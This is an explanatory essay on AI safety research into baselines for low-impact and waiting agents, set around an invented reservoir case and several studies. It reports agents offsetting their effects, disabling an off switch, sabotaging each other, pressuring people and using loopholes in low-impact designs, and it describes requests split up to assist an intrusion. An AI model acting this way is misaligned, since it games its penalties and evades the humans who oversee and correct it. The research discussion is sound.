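# What counts as the status quo when people and other AI systems keep acting before a decision is made

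## The question: what is the status quo when others keep acting?

In AI safety research, a baseline is the state or course of events against which researchers measure the effects of an agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Baselines come up wherever designers want an AI to achieve something without changing much else. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of that research, describe a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise happen. To apply this test, an AI needs some picture of what would otherwise happen, which they call a default world.

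An AI also needs a baseline in order to wait. Suppose it refers a question it should not settle alone, such as how a district should use its water, to the people or body with authority to answer. While the decision is pending, the AI should keep the matter open, which means it should not use up the thing under discussion or make one answer easier to reach than another. To do that, it has to know what leaving things as they are would involve.

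Doing nothing does not settle what the status quo is, because people, companies and other AI systems keep acting, and some of their actions change the thing awaiting a decision. Inaction can also have large effects of its own. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car that crashes because it does nothing as it enters a bend. A waiting AI that sees a river fall or a market shift therefore needs some way to tell whether the change disturbs the status quo or is part of it.

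### Three candidates

The simplest candidate is the frozen baseline, the world as it was when the AI referred the question. It needs no forecast, and anyone with a good record of that day can check it. But others have kept changing the world since then. Naiff and Goel discuss a similar baseline, the state in which the agent first found the world. They set it aside because an agent that tries to keep the world in that state has a reason to reverse other people's changes as well as its own. Stopping others' actions to keep the world close to a baseline is called interference, and an AI that held the world to the frozen baseline would interfere in this way even if it had meant only to wait.

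Even which date defines the status quo is open to dispute. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), a US Supreme Court case, deals with requests to suspend a new law while the courts decide whether it is valid, which often takes one to three years or longer. Kavanaugh lists four situations that might be the status quo in the meantime: the one before the law passed, the one after it passed but before any judge stepped in, the one after the trial court's interim ruling, and the one after the appeal court's. All four are defensible, and Kavanaugh finds "no good blanket answer". Always using the same one would not help either, because choosing the situation before enactment would block some plainly valid laws for years, and choosing the one just after it would keep some plainly invalid laws in force.

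Kavanaugh's solution is to estimate which side will probably win. That is reasonable for a court, whose job is to judge such cases. It is much less attractive for an AI that referred a question because it should not answer it itself, since by acting on its own guess about the answer it would still be relying indirectly on its own judgment.

The predicted baseline is the course events would take if this agent did nothing and everyone else carried on. Most work on the side effects of AI agents uses some version of it, called an inaction baseline. Because the forecast already includes other people's actions, the agent has no reason to counteract them. But this makes whatever others are going to do part of the status quo, including things they have no right to do.

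The rightful baseline is the course events would take if everyone did only what they are entitled or obliged to do. Its contrast with the predicted baseline is much like one that *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article by Kiener, traces to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick separated a statistical baseline (what normally happens) from a moral one (what morality requires). He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick's statistical baseline differs a little from the predicted one because it includes the owner's own habits, whereas a predicted baseline assumes that the agent in question does nothing. Both have the weakness of counting wrongdoing as part of the status quo once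 it is regular enough.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the point in mathematical form. They measure the harm an action does to a person against a default action, which the analyst has to specify and which need not be "do nothing". Where the outcomes are certain, the formula comes down to

harm = max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

where U is how well off the person ends up. Where the outcome of the default is uncertain, they average over the possibilities.

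In their example, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the sensible default is that she gives him nothing, so both terms are 0 and she has harmed nobody. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has paid in advance, the default is that she hands over the clubs, so withholding them does Bob a harm of 1.

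Alice behaves the same way in both versions, and the forecast in both is that Bob goes without clubs if she does nothing. A predicted baseline therefore cannot distinguish the stranger from the customer, which only a fact about what Bob is due can do. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also compares outcomes with a default. It allows that the default may depend on the context and that people may disagree about it, as they do over whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm. If Alice had given Bob new clubs every year for a decade, he might count on the next set even without a contract, so a prediction about what people usually do can become something like a right over time.

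### A reservoir and two waiting systems

An invented case shows how widely the three baselines can differ. A reservoir holds 100 units of water. In ten weeks a council will rule on how the water is used, and no rain will fall before then. Each week, farmers draw 3 units, AI system A draws 1 for its owner, and AI system B draws 2 for a different owner. Both systems could stop pumping until the council rules.

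The frozen baseline is 100. A's predicted baseline leaves out only A's pumping, which gives 100 − 10 × (3 + 2) = 50. B's predicted baseline leaves out only B's pumping, which gives 100 − 10 × (3 + 1) = 60. For the rightful baseline, suppose the farmers' legal quota is 2 units a week, they are exceeding it, and neither system has any right to draw before the ruling. The level would then be 100 − 10 × 2 = 80.

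| Who draws water for ten weeks | Final level | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | Frozen baseline |
| Farmers, within their quota | 80 | Rightful baseline |
| Farmers, at their actual rate | 70 | The world in which both systems wait |
| Farmers and A | 60 | B's predicted baseline |
| Farmers and B | 50 | A's predicted baseline |
| Farmers, A and B | 40 | The world in which nobody waits |

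If both systems wait, the level is 70. Neither forecast gives that number, because A's assumes that B pumps and B's assumes that A pumps. Each forecast is correct if only its own system waits, but wrong if both do. The two baselines are also incompatible, since B would have to both pump and not pump in the same ten weeks for both to come true.

The mismatch causes practical harm. Suppose the owners let each system use any water above its own baseline, treating it as spare. Both wait, the level stands at 70, and A finds 20 spare units while B finds 10. If they take them, the level drops to 40, where it would have been if neither had waited. This would happen with other figures too, because each system's surplus is the water the other left in the reservoir, so together they use everything their waiting saved. A stricter design that treated any departure from the baseline as a fault would hardly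 be better, because A would then have a reason to pump out 20 units just to bring the level down to its forecast.

The gap widens as the number of systems grows. If ten systems replace A and B and each draws 0.3 units a week, the total stays at 3. Each system now forecasts a level of 40 if none of them stop and 43 if it alone stops, whereas the level would be 70 if all ten stopped. Because its own restraint appears to save only 3 units, its owner might reasonably wonder why it should stop.

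The rightful baseline doesn't help the two systems either. Even if both wait as they should, the reservoir will still end at 70, because the farmers are taking 10 units more than they are entitled to. To reach 80, A or B would have to restrain the farmers or put the water back, and nobody has given either of them that job. The figure of 80 seems more useful for working out who has used what, which the council may want to know when it rules.

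One fix is to tell each system what the other will do. If A knows that B will wait, A's forecast becomes 70, and B's does too if it knows that A will wait. The two would then have a joint baseline, a single reference course that both agree to use. But whether A can be sure that B will wait depends on B's choice, which depends on B's forecast of A. So one of them has to commit first, or someone outside has to instruct them both.

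Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had some action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Suppose two factories beside a river each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. They choose at the same moment, and both dump. Neither could have saved the fish by holding back, because the other's 20 kg was enough to kill them, so nobody is responsible under this definition. The reservoir has the same structure if one of the council's options, say a reserve for the town, needs 65 units. Neither A nor B can protect that option by waiting alone, but they can if both wait. Each could pump for ten weeks and truthfully report that its own conduct had not closed off any option.

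Jiang and Naumov's remedy is to have the factories choose one after the other. If the second factory sees that the first has not dumped, it decides whether the fish survive and is responsible for the outcome. They compare this with road signs and priority rules, which settle who must give way at a junction. If the first factory dumps anyway, nobody is directly responsible for the dead fish, but Jiang and Naumov hold the first factory responsible for that gap in responsibility. When the order is fixed, each party knows what the others have already done, but two AI systems with different owners may have no shared rule for who goes first.

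### Whose actions count, and who settles a conflict

Every such case raises two questions: whose predicted actions count as part of the status quo, and who decides when baselines conflict?

A better model of the world does not seem to be enough to settle whose actions count. Richens and colleagues compare two stories. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilful thief from taking $2. In the other, a captor is about to torture Bob to death, and a bystander who cannot reach them shoots Bob to spare him that. The stories have the same causal structure, in which someone injures Bob and thereby prevents someone else from injuring him more. Yet most people would say that the first thief harmed Bob, and many would say that the bystander did not. To match those judgments, Richens and colleagues exclude the second thief's predicted theft from the comparison but include the captor's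 predicted torture. That choice rests on a moral view about which of other people's intentions may serve as an excuse, and a waiting AI that says the water would have gone anyway relies on a view of the same kind.

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in which both sides know all the facts. A hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system with a human reader, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital compares the death with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which it defends as the best policy available. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, and they count it as a merit of their definition that it makes such disagreements explicit. That is reasonable for an analysis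 of harm, but two AI systems in the middle of a ten-week wait also need somebody to choose the default.

Little research addresses this exact problem for AI. Richens and colleagues work with the simplest case, a single agent taking a single action. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, observe that earlier work on side effects mostly covers single agents or treats other agents as part of the environment. They study robots that do no damage separately but cause problems together, such as when several carry large shelves through a warehouse corridor at once and block it. A central monitor calculates how much each robot could have reduced the problem and divides the penalty accordingly. This settles who decides, but only for a centrally monitored fleet, and no robot in the study is waiting for anyone's decision.

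The need for an answer is growing. Anthropic's study *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents are taking on more work in shared codebases and markets, and that very little is known about how they behave among other agents there. When the company gave three agents incompatible targets for one shared system, they began to sabotage one another's work. Those agents were pursuing tasks rather than waiting for a decision, so the result bears only indirectly on what counts as the status quo, but it suggests what may happen when nobody has said whose version of events prevails.

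Most of the practical experience with this question comes from outside AI research. Programmers have long had to queue changes to code that colleagues are still editing, and regulators and courts have long had to define the status quo while permits, mergers and borders await a ruling. The people and institutions in the legal cases can sue, negotiate and answer for what they did, but AI systems mostly cannot. A rule that works among states or companies may therefore work for AI systems only if each system has an owner or supervisor to answer for it.

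## Test agents that share a room with someone who keeps acting

Researchers have tested several of these baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms where a software agent moves one square at a time. Some of the rooms contain a person who keeps acting regardless of what the agent does. Each agent has a task that its designers want it to finish without disturbing anything else, and none of the agents is waiting for a decision.

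### How an impact penalty works

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means that they try out actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settle on the behaviour that earns the most. A reward for crossing the room leaves out everything the designer forgot to mention, such as a vase standing in the way. An impact penalty is an attempt to cover all such omissions at once. At every step, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

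total reward = r − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the current state and the baseline state, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the little time that the agent saves by walking through a vase. It does not outweigh the reward for making an omelette, which nobody can do without breaking eggs.

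The designer still has to choose the distance and the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tried three distances. Unreachability is how hard it would be for the agent to get from the current state to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d = average over all states s of max{0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)}

Here R(x, y) is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks as the journey from x gets longer, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach y. Some versions ignore the length of the journey, so only irreversible losses count. The third distance, attainable utility, comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and colleagues. It compares how well the agent could pursue a range of arbitrary goals from each state.

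They combined these distances with three baselines. The starting state baseline is the world when the agent began, so it is the frozen baseline with the agent's start in place of the date of referral. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Both inaction baselines are predicted baselines, but the stepwise one takes the agent's earlier actions as given.

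### The sushi and the vase

The first room is a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right, towards a hungry person who eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, so the agent gains no reward by touching the sushi.

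Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, repeated the training 20 times, and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 meant taking the sushi. With the starting state baseline, the agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and is penalised for that loss although the person caused it. The agents scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline as well.

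An agent with the starting state baseline and the unreachability distance left the sushi alone, which looks like an exception. It did so only because its penalty had no influence on its choices. The agent could not restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at the maximum throughout.

In the second room, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The starting state baseline works well here because the vase starts out intact. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using five of the eight versions of the distance took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes results, including wanted ones, to return to its baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every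 remaining step, and the agent can end the penalty by letting it break. The versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided the problem, because the agent can always put the vase back after lifting it. The reservoir system that pumps out 20 units of water to lower the level to its own forecast has the same incentive to offset.

Stepwise inaction led to neither fault, because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. After the agent lifts the vase, the baseline for the next step includes a safe vase, so the agent has nothing left to offset.

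These results suggest that a waiting AI should use stepwise inaction, but the evidence is thin. The worlds are tiny, the experimenters gave the agent a perfect forecast of what would follow if it did nothing, and the hungry person is little more than part of the belt. Another test shows that the baseline alone doesn't determine what an agent does. In it, an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. Under the initial inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if they were penalized only for losses, and left it alone if they were penalized for any difference. Disabling the switch gives the agent more options than doing nothing would, and a penalty for losses ignores gains. An AI that is supposed to wait for people's decision would also need to leave the switch alone, whichever baseline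 it had.

### When keeping options open leads to interference

An AI told simply to keep as many options open as possible, with no baseline to compare against, can have a reason to interfere with people. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) examines an agent that earns extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks that somebody might give it later. Breaking a vase would rule out any task that involves putting flowers in it, so the agent takes care of the vase. But a person eating lunch also rules out any later task that involves the food, so the agent has a reason to take the food away.

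They define an interference incentive by setting the reward for the current task to zero. The agent has this incentive if some other policy would then earn more of the extra reward than its default policy, such as doing nothing.

Their smallest example has two states. The world drifts from state 0 to state 1 by default and can never return, but the agent can hold it in state 0. Let F(0) and F(1) be the chances that the later task requires state 0 or state 1. Holding the world still pays whenever

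F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

where γ, a number just below 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If γ is 0.99, the agent should block the change unless the task that needs the old state is less than about a hundredth as likely as the one that needs the new state. From state 0 both tasks are still possible, and the second merely takes one more step. So an AI told only to keep every answer available until the council rules would have a strong reason to stop the farmers from pumping.

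To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy from the start. Both agents then attempt the later task, and the real one earns credit only once both have finished. If they need n and n′ steps, the credit is γ^max(n, n′), so the real agent gains nothing by keeping a task possible if the default course of events would have ruled it out. They prove that this removes the incentive in worlds without chance. In the sushi restaurant, the agent interfered in every episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

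They state that the default course need not be safe or good, and that a bad outcome that would have happened anyway does not count as the agent's side effect. They leave the choice of default policy to future work.

### Where stepwise inaction fails

Stepwise inaction handles delayed effects poorly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Designers therefore have the agent forecast further ahead, comparing what follows from its action with what follows from doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized for the breakage when it lets go of the vase.

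Victoria Krakovna, who is first author on both papers, gives an example that this repair doesn't cover. An agent has to drive along a straight road toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps rolling unless the agent does something. The forecast at the start shows the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for that when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. By the time it nears the light, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty and braking would probably add one. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car stays parked and the pedestrian is unharmed, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

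The 2020 paper describes a milder case, in which the agent opens a door to go to the shops and the wind then blows over a vase indoors. Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door and then has no reason to close it.

The next table compares the three cases. The entries for the car come from argument, and those for the sushi and the vase come from experiments.

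| Baseline | Sushi and a hungry person | Vase on the belt | Car approaching a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi with two of three distances | Keeps the vase safe | Has a reason to brake |
| Initial inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back in five of eight versions | Has a reason to brake |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Has no reason to brake |

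Because of such cases, Krakovna and colleagues recommended initial inaction in 2020, although their earlier experiments had favoured stepwise inaction. To prevent offsetting, Krakovna suggests changing the task reward. If the agent earns reward at every step while the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting it, it loses more than it gains by putting the vase back. This incentive seems right to me, but the designer has to specify which results are wanted.

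Timing matters in the same way for a waiting AI. Suppose system A opens a sluice on Monday and asks the council on Tuesday what to do about the water. If A's baseline is a forecast that starts on Tuesday, it already includes the falling water level, so A can let the reservoir drain while it waits. A baseline that starts before Monday gives A a reason to close the sluice. A predicted baseline must therefore start early enough to exclude whatever the AI had already set in motion.

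### A person who might knock over a vase

So far the forecasts have been certain, but in an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case that involves chance. A person enters the room where the agent is and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person does this, and it should not break the vase itself when the person doesn't.

The obvious forecast, an average, penalizes the agent as much for the person's accident as for its own. If an intact vase counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the average baseline is 0.9. The world falls 0.9 short of that baseline if the person knocks the vase over, and also if the person does no damage and the agent breaks it. The agent can therefore avoid a penalty for the person's accident by steering the person away. The two penalties are equal because the baseline describes a vase that is nine-tenths intact,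 which doesn't occur in any actual course of events.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent should compare the outcome of its actions with what would have happened in that particular case if it had done nothing. If the person was going to knock the vase over, the baseline is 0 and the agent receives no penalty for breaking it. If not, the baseline is 1 and the agent receives the full penalty. This comparison is easy in a simulation, because the programmer can rerun the same episode with the same random numbers and an idle agent. They see no clear way to make it outside a simulation.

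A waiting AI could approximate the baseline afterwards by replacing its earlier guess with a record of what the farmers actually pumped. This works as long as the farmers would have pumped the same amount without the AI, which is doubtful once they can see what it is doing.

### When the other person reacts

Turner modeled this problem as a game between a human and a machine, where the human can stand for everybody else. Turner assumes the machine can correctly predict the outcome of every plan, including how the human would respond. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the question of who is responsible for which effects.

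He starts with a single choice. The machine compares what happens if it acts with what happens if it does nothing, and anything that happens only if it acts counts as its effect. If it presses a button that destroys a city, the destruction counts. This naive comparison is the ordinary inaction baseline, and it works for a single choice.

Turner next lets both players act over many turns, though neither can yet change which moves are open to the other. The human sees what the machine does and may change plans. Under the naive comparison, everything the human then does differently counts as the machine's effect. Turner thinks this ignores the human's right to change their mind. So in his imagined world, the machine does nothing, but the human acts as if they had watched it carry out its plan. The human's new actions then occur in both worlds, so they no longer count as the machine's effect.

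That repair fails when one player's move creates an option for the other. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left, and the human, who can only reach it there, decides to break it. In the imagined world, the human tries to do the same, but the vase never moved, so it survives. Because the vase breaks only in the real world, the machine is blamed for the human's decision.

Turner's final version assesses the machine's plan one action at a time. When the machine assesses the push, the human behaves as they would have before seeing it, so the only difference is that the vase has moved. When it assesses its next action, the vase has already moved and the human breaks it whether or not the machine takes that action, so the breakage cancels out. Turner adds that the machine should be penalized only for effects that actually occur. Otherwise, a machine that pushed a vase off a table and caught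 it would be penalized for a breakage that never happened.

The human's choice now counts as the human's own, but Turner saw that this lets a machine get other people to do damage, by threatening them if necessary. If the machine is instead held responsible for other people's reactions, it has an incentive to keep them from reacting. He doubted that any neat formula could distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which they happen to break it, because the difference depends on which kinds of influence we judge acceptable.

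We can test this with the reservoir. Suppose A has stopped pumping and its only remaining task is to tell the farmers about the council's hearing. Once the farmers learn that the council may cut their quota, they will draw 5 units a week instead of 3 while they can. If A tells them at the start of the ten weeks, the reservoir loses an extra 20 units.

If A is penalized for that loss, it can avoid most of the penalty by sending the notice a week before the ruling, when the extra loss would be only 2 units. It can avoid all of it by sending the notice at once and locking the farmers' pumps at 3 units a week. If the penalty depends only on the water level, locking the pumps is the best plan, as Turner feared. Krakovna objected that stopping people from acting is itself a very large effect, so a penalty might lead the machine to avoid influencing people unduly. That could happen only if the distance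 counts the farmers' control of their own pumps. Even then, A would prefer to send the notice late, which would give the farmers a week to prepare for a hearing about their livelihoods. So the first half of Turner's conclusion holds, although A may restrain the farmers by delaying the notice instead of locking their pumps.

If A is not held responsible for the loss, it faces no penalty for sending the notice. An owner who would gain from a low reservoir could have A send it at once in the most alarming terms, and A could truthfully say that it had not pumped any water. Without such an owner, A might do no harm, but it would still have no reason to choose calmer wording. The second half of the conclusion also holds.

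There is an option between these two. Krakovna points out that if a stepwise forecast includes people's reactions, the machine is penalized for them when it acts, and afterwards they are part of the baseline. A would then have a reason not to send an alarming notice, but no reason to stop the farmers once they had begun to respond. Krakovna regards such caution as desirable on the whole, while Turner worries that the machine would restrict people beforehand as much as it could. An AI awaiting a decision should avoid provoking changes to the thing under discussion, so penalizing it for reactions when it acts looks like the better arrangement. It would also need a separate ban on tampering with other people's pumps, because that ban depends on what the farmers are entitled to do, which a forecast cannot determine.

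### Measuring from what people expected

Another objection concerns what "doing nothing" means for someone in the middle of an activity. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, considered the other drivers on a road. If the stepwise baseline applied to them, it would compare their driving with a world in which they all lost consciousness at the wheel. That world is full of crashes and traffic jams, so every driver would count as having an enormous impact on others by continuing to drive. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed the same weakness when the agent is the driver. On a winding road, an agent that does nothing crashes, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

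Shah instead proposed measuring impact against what people expected the agent to do. People expect drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no impact, but passing out and causing a crash would have a large one.

Krakovna replied that inaction could mean that the driver never left the garage, which is the initial inaction baseline. Shah answered that the roads would then always be empty in the baseline, so a motorist who couldn't race along them would be suffering an impact all day. It is also unclear when a human driver's inaction should begin, since people's lives aren't divided into episodes. Krakovna also argued that an expectation is just as hypothetical as a forecast and harder to obtain. It is subjective, and a person may not have just one, since someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming.

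Shah accepted much of this. The proposal was meant to explain what people experience as an impact, and Shah had no clear way to turn it into code. But it has an advantage for a waiting AI that neither of them was looking for, which is that the AI's owner can create the expectation by announcing what the AI will do until the decision comes. If A's owner publicly promises that A will stop pumping, the farmers and the council can plan around that, and anyone can compare what A does with the promise.

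The announcement would have to meet some standard, though. An owner could announce that A would pump 10 units a week and then present 9 as restraint. The farmers may also expect A to keep pumping as it always has while the council expects it to stop, and somebody then has to decide whose expectation counts. In Shah's example, the traffic rules have largely settled that question, so drivers expect each other to do roughly what they are obliged to do. Most things an AI might be waiting on don't yet have comparable rules.

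### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research applies these baselines to new kinds of agent without settling the older disputes. For agents built on language models, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) measures the penalty at each step from a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also compares each action with a null action. It counts a change as a side effect only if the change reaches a listed outside system, such as a ledger or a production database, and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse it on its own. Such comparisons still have the red-light problem. If an agent has placed an order that will ship unless someone cancels it, letting it ship is the same as doing nothing.

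In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) test agents in situations where doing nothing leaves a person in danger. They based their gridworlds on an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 at each step, and can smash vats. In one room, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the shortest route. Agents with only the task reward smashed it to save time, and so freed the person in 98.7% of cases. When the experimenters added a penalty for side effects, measured against a stepwise inaction baseline, the rate fell to 0.3%.

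The penalty worked as designed. The person would have stayed in the vat if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline included their being trapped, and the broken vat was the only change to penalise. Tong and colleagues raised the rescue rate to 99.8% by adding a reward based on how the agent would value being in the trapped person's position. An AI that waits for a council's decision would need something similar, because people can get into danger while the council deliberates. But the trapped person in these rooms never moves, so the experiment doesn't test how the agent would treat someone with plans of their own.

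The inaction baseline can also be used to judge a whole design before anyone deploys it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define baseline value as the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent and human activity continues. An agent that does worse than this is harmful. To measure how harmful it is, they add a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below baseline value, while a catastrophe brings the world a substantial part of the way down to orthogonal value, undoing much of what people have built.

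Marklund and colleagues average over everything that might happen. That step caused the problem in the example of the clumsy visitor and the vase, but it does no harm here because they are grading a design in advance and the agent gets no reward for steering the visitor away. Their definition removes a single agent from the world and leaves the rest running, so if two penalised AIs share that world, each one's baseline still includes the other.

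## Two low-impact AIs that aim one laser

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes two AIs, each with an impact penalty that ignores the other AI. Each plans as if the other were off, although both are almost certainly on, so together they can do something that neither would do alone.

In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied the right coordinates. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Saving the planet would be an enormous change from that world, so an AI penalized for its impact would not supply the coordinates.

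They therefore split the job. AI X works out the x-coordinate and AI Y the y-coordinate. The signal that switches each AI on has a small chance of failing, so neither AI can be certain that the other is running. If Y is off, X's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate and otherwise change very little. If Y is on, X's goal treats all outcomes as equally good, or nearly so. Y's goal is the same with the roles reversed.

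Nobody has to deceive X, which may be highly confident that Y is on. The design works through what X values, not through what it believes. If p is the probability that Y is off, X ranks its possible actions by

p × (score of the action if Y is off) + (1 − p) × (a constant)

The constant adds the same amount to every action, so it cannot affect their ranking, even if p is one in a million. As long as X cannot influence whether Y is on, X chooses what it would choose if Y were certainly off.

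| | Y is off | Y is on |
|---|---|---|
| X is off | No coordinates, laser misses | Only the y-coordinate, laser misses |
| X is on | Only the x-coordinate, laser misses | Both coordinates, laser hits |

X measures its impact by comparing being on with being off in a world without Y. The laser misses either way, so X counts as low-impact, and so does Y by the same reasoning. The laser hits only when both are on. The designers fully expect that to happen, but neither AI's penalty covers it.

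Both AIs measure from the same starting point, a world with neither of them running, but they make conflicting assumptions about each other while they act. X plans for a world where X is on and Y is off, and Y plans for the reverse, so events cannot match both plans. The design depends on this mismatch, which was an accident in the reservoir example.

The penalties still discourage some dangerous actions. If X tried to escape from its computer or hide something dangerous in its coordinate, that would change the world even with Y off, so X would be penalized. But in a follow-up forum post, *High impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong described a serious flaw. X could build a robot that outputs the right coordinate if Y is off and does something else if Y is on. The penalty restrains the robot only if Y is off, and Y is almost certainly on. Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme version,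 a rule under which nothing happens if Y is off and a nuclear war starts if Y is on. They know of no easy way to exclude such rules.

The design also fails if the AIs can observe each other. Two robots in the same room would each have to act as if the other were inactive while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Systems waiting for the same council could usually see each other's effects in the water level, so the design would not suit them.

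People can also use the same structure to do harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes an intruder who asks an AI to explain an unfamiliar system's architecture, interpret its logs and adapt existing code. Each request is permissible, but together the answers may make the intrusion feasible.

### When each AI is the other's excuse

Under the opposite assumption, two AIs can do damage that nobody planned. Suppose the district also has a reserve tank holding 10 units, and the council has yet to decide whether to keep it for droughts. Systems A and B can each empty it overnight. A forecasts that B will do so, which makes A's predicted baseline an empty tank. If A opens the valve as well, the tank is still empty, so A's effect is zero. B makes the same forecast about A and also calculates that its own effect is zero. Both forecasts prove correct, because both systems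 open the valve, and the council has no reserve left to decide about.

Aiming the laser takes both AIs, but each assesses its own impact as if the other were absent. In the tank example, either AI could empty the tank alone, and each assumes that the other will. In both cases, the AIs' separate assessments miss their combined effect.

One repair is to have every AI assume that the others are off. Armstrong and Levinstein propose something similar, which they call a patch for one particular problem. Because a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, they suggest making each one indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Assuming the others are off keeps the tank from being drained, because without B, A's draining takes the level from 10 to 0.

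It doesn't save the reservoir, though. Suppose again that ten systems would each draw 3 units before the ruling, and that the town's option needs 65. If one system assumes that the other nine are off, its pumping takes the level from 70 to 67, which leaves the option open. But all ten reason this way, and the level ends at 40. If the system instead assumes that the other nine will pump, waiting again seems to save only 3 units, too few to keep the option open. Under either assumption, the system fails to account for the combined effect of all ten.

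Groups of language models already show this kind of redundancy. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tests what happens to harmful behaviour when a single message between agents is removed. In most of the qualifying violations that the agents themselves generated, the information was redundant, so removing any one message did not stop the behaviour, and an auditor who tested the messages one at a time would have cleared them all.

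### Asking what a set of acts does together

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, where either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off by firing, given that the other also fires. If only the effects of each separate act mattered, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit found absurd. He concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

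Parfit decides which acts belong to the set by finding the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The group must be the smallest one so that it excludes bystanders. The man would also have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire played no part in his death.

It also excuses some people who take part. In another of Parfit's cases, someone has given a man a fatal, painful poison. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that kills the dying man immediately and painlessly. Only the poisoner belongs to the group, because the man would have been safe if the poisoner had acted differently. Similarly, if B has already opened the tank's valve and nobody can close it, A does no wrong by catching some of the water for a hospital.

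But if A and B both drain the tank, both belong to the group, since the tank would have stayed full only if both had waited. An agent should therefore check both whether its own act will do harm and whether that act will be "one of a set of acts that will together harm other people".

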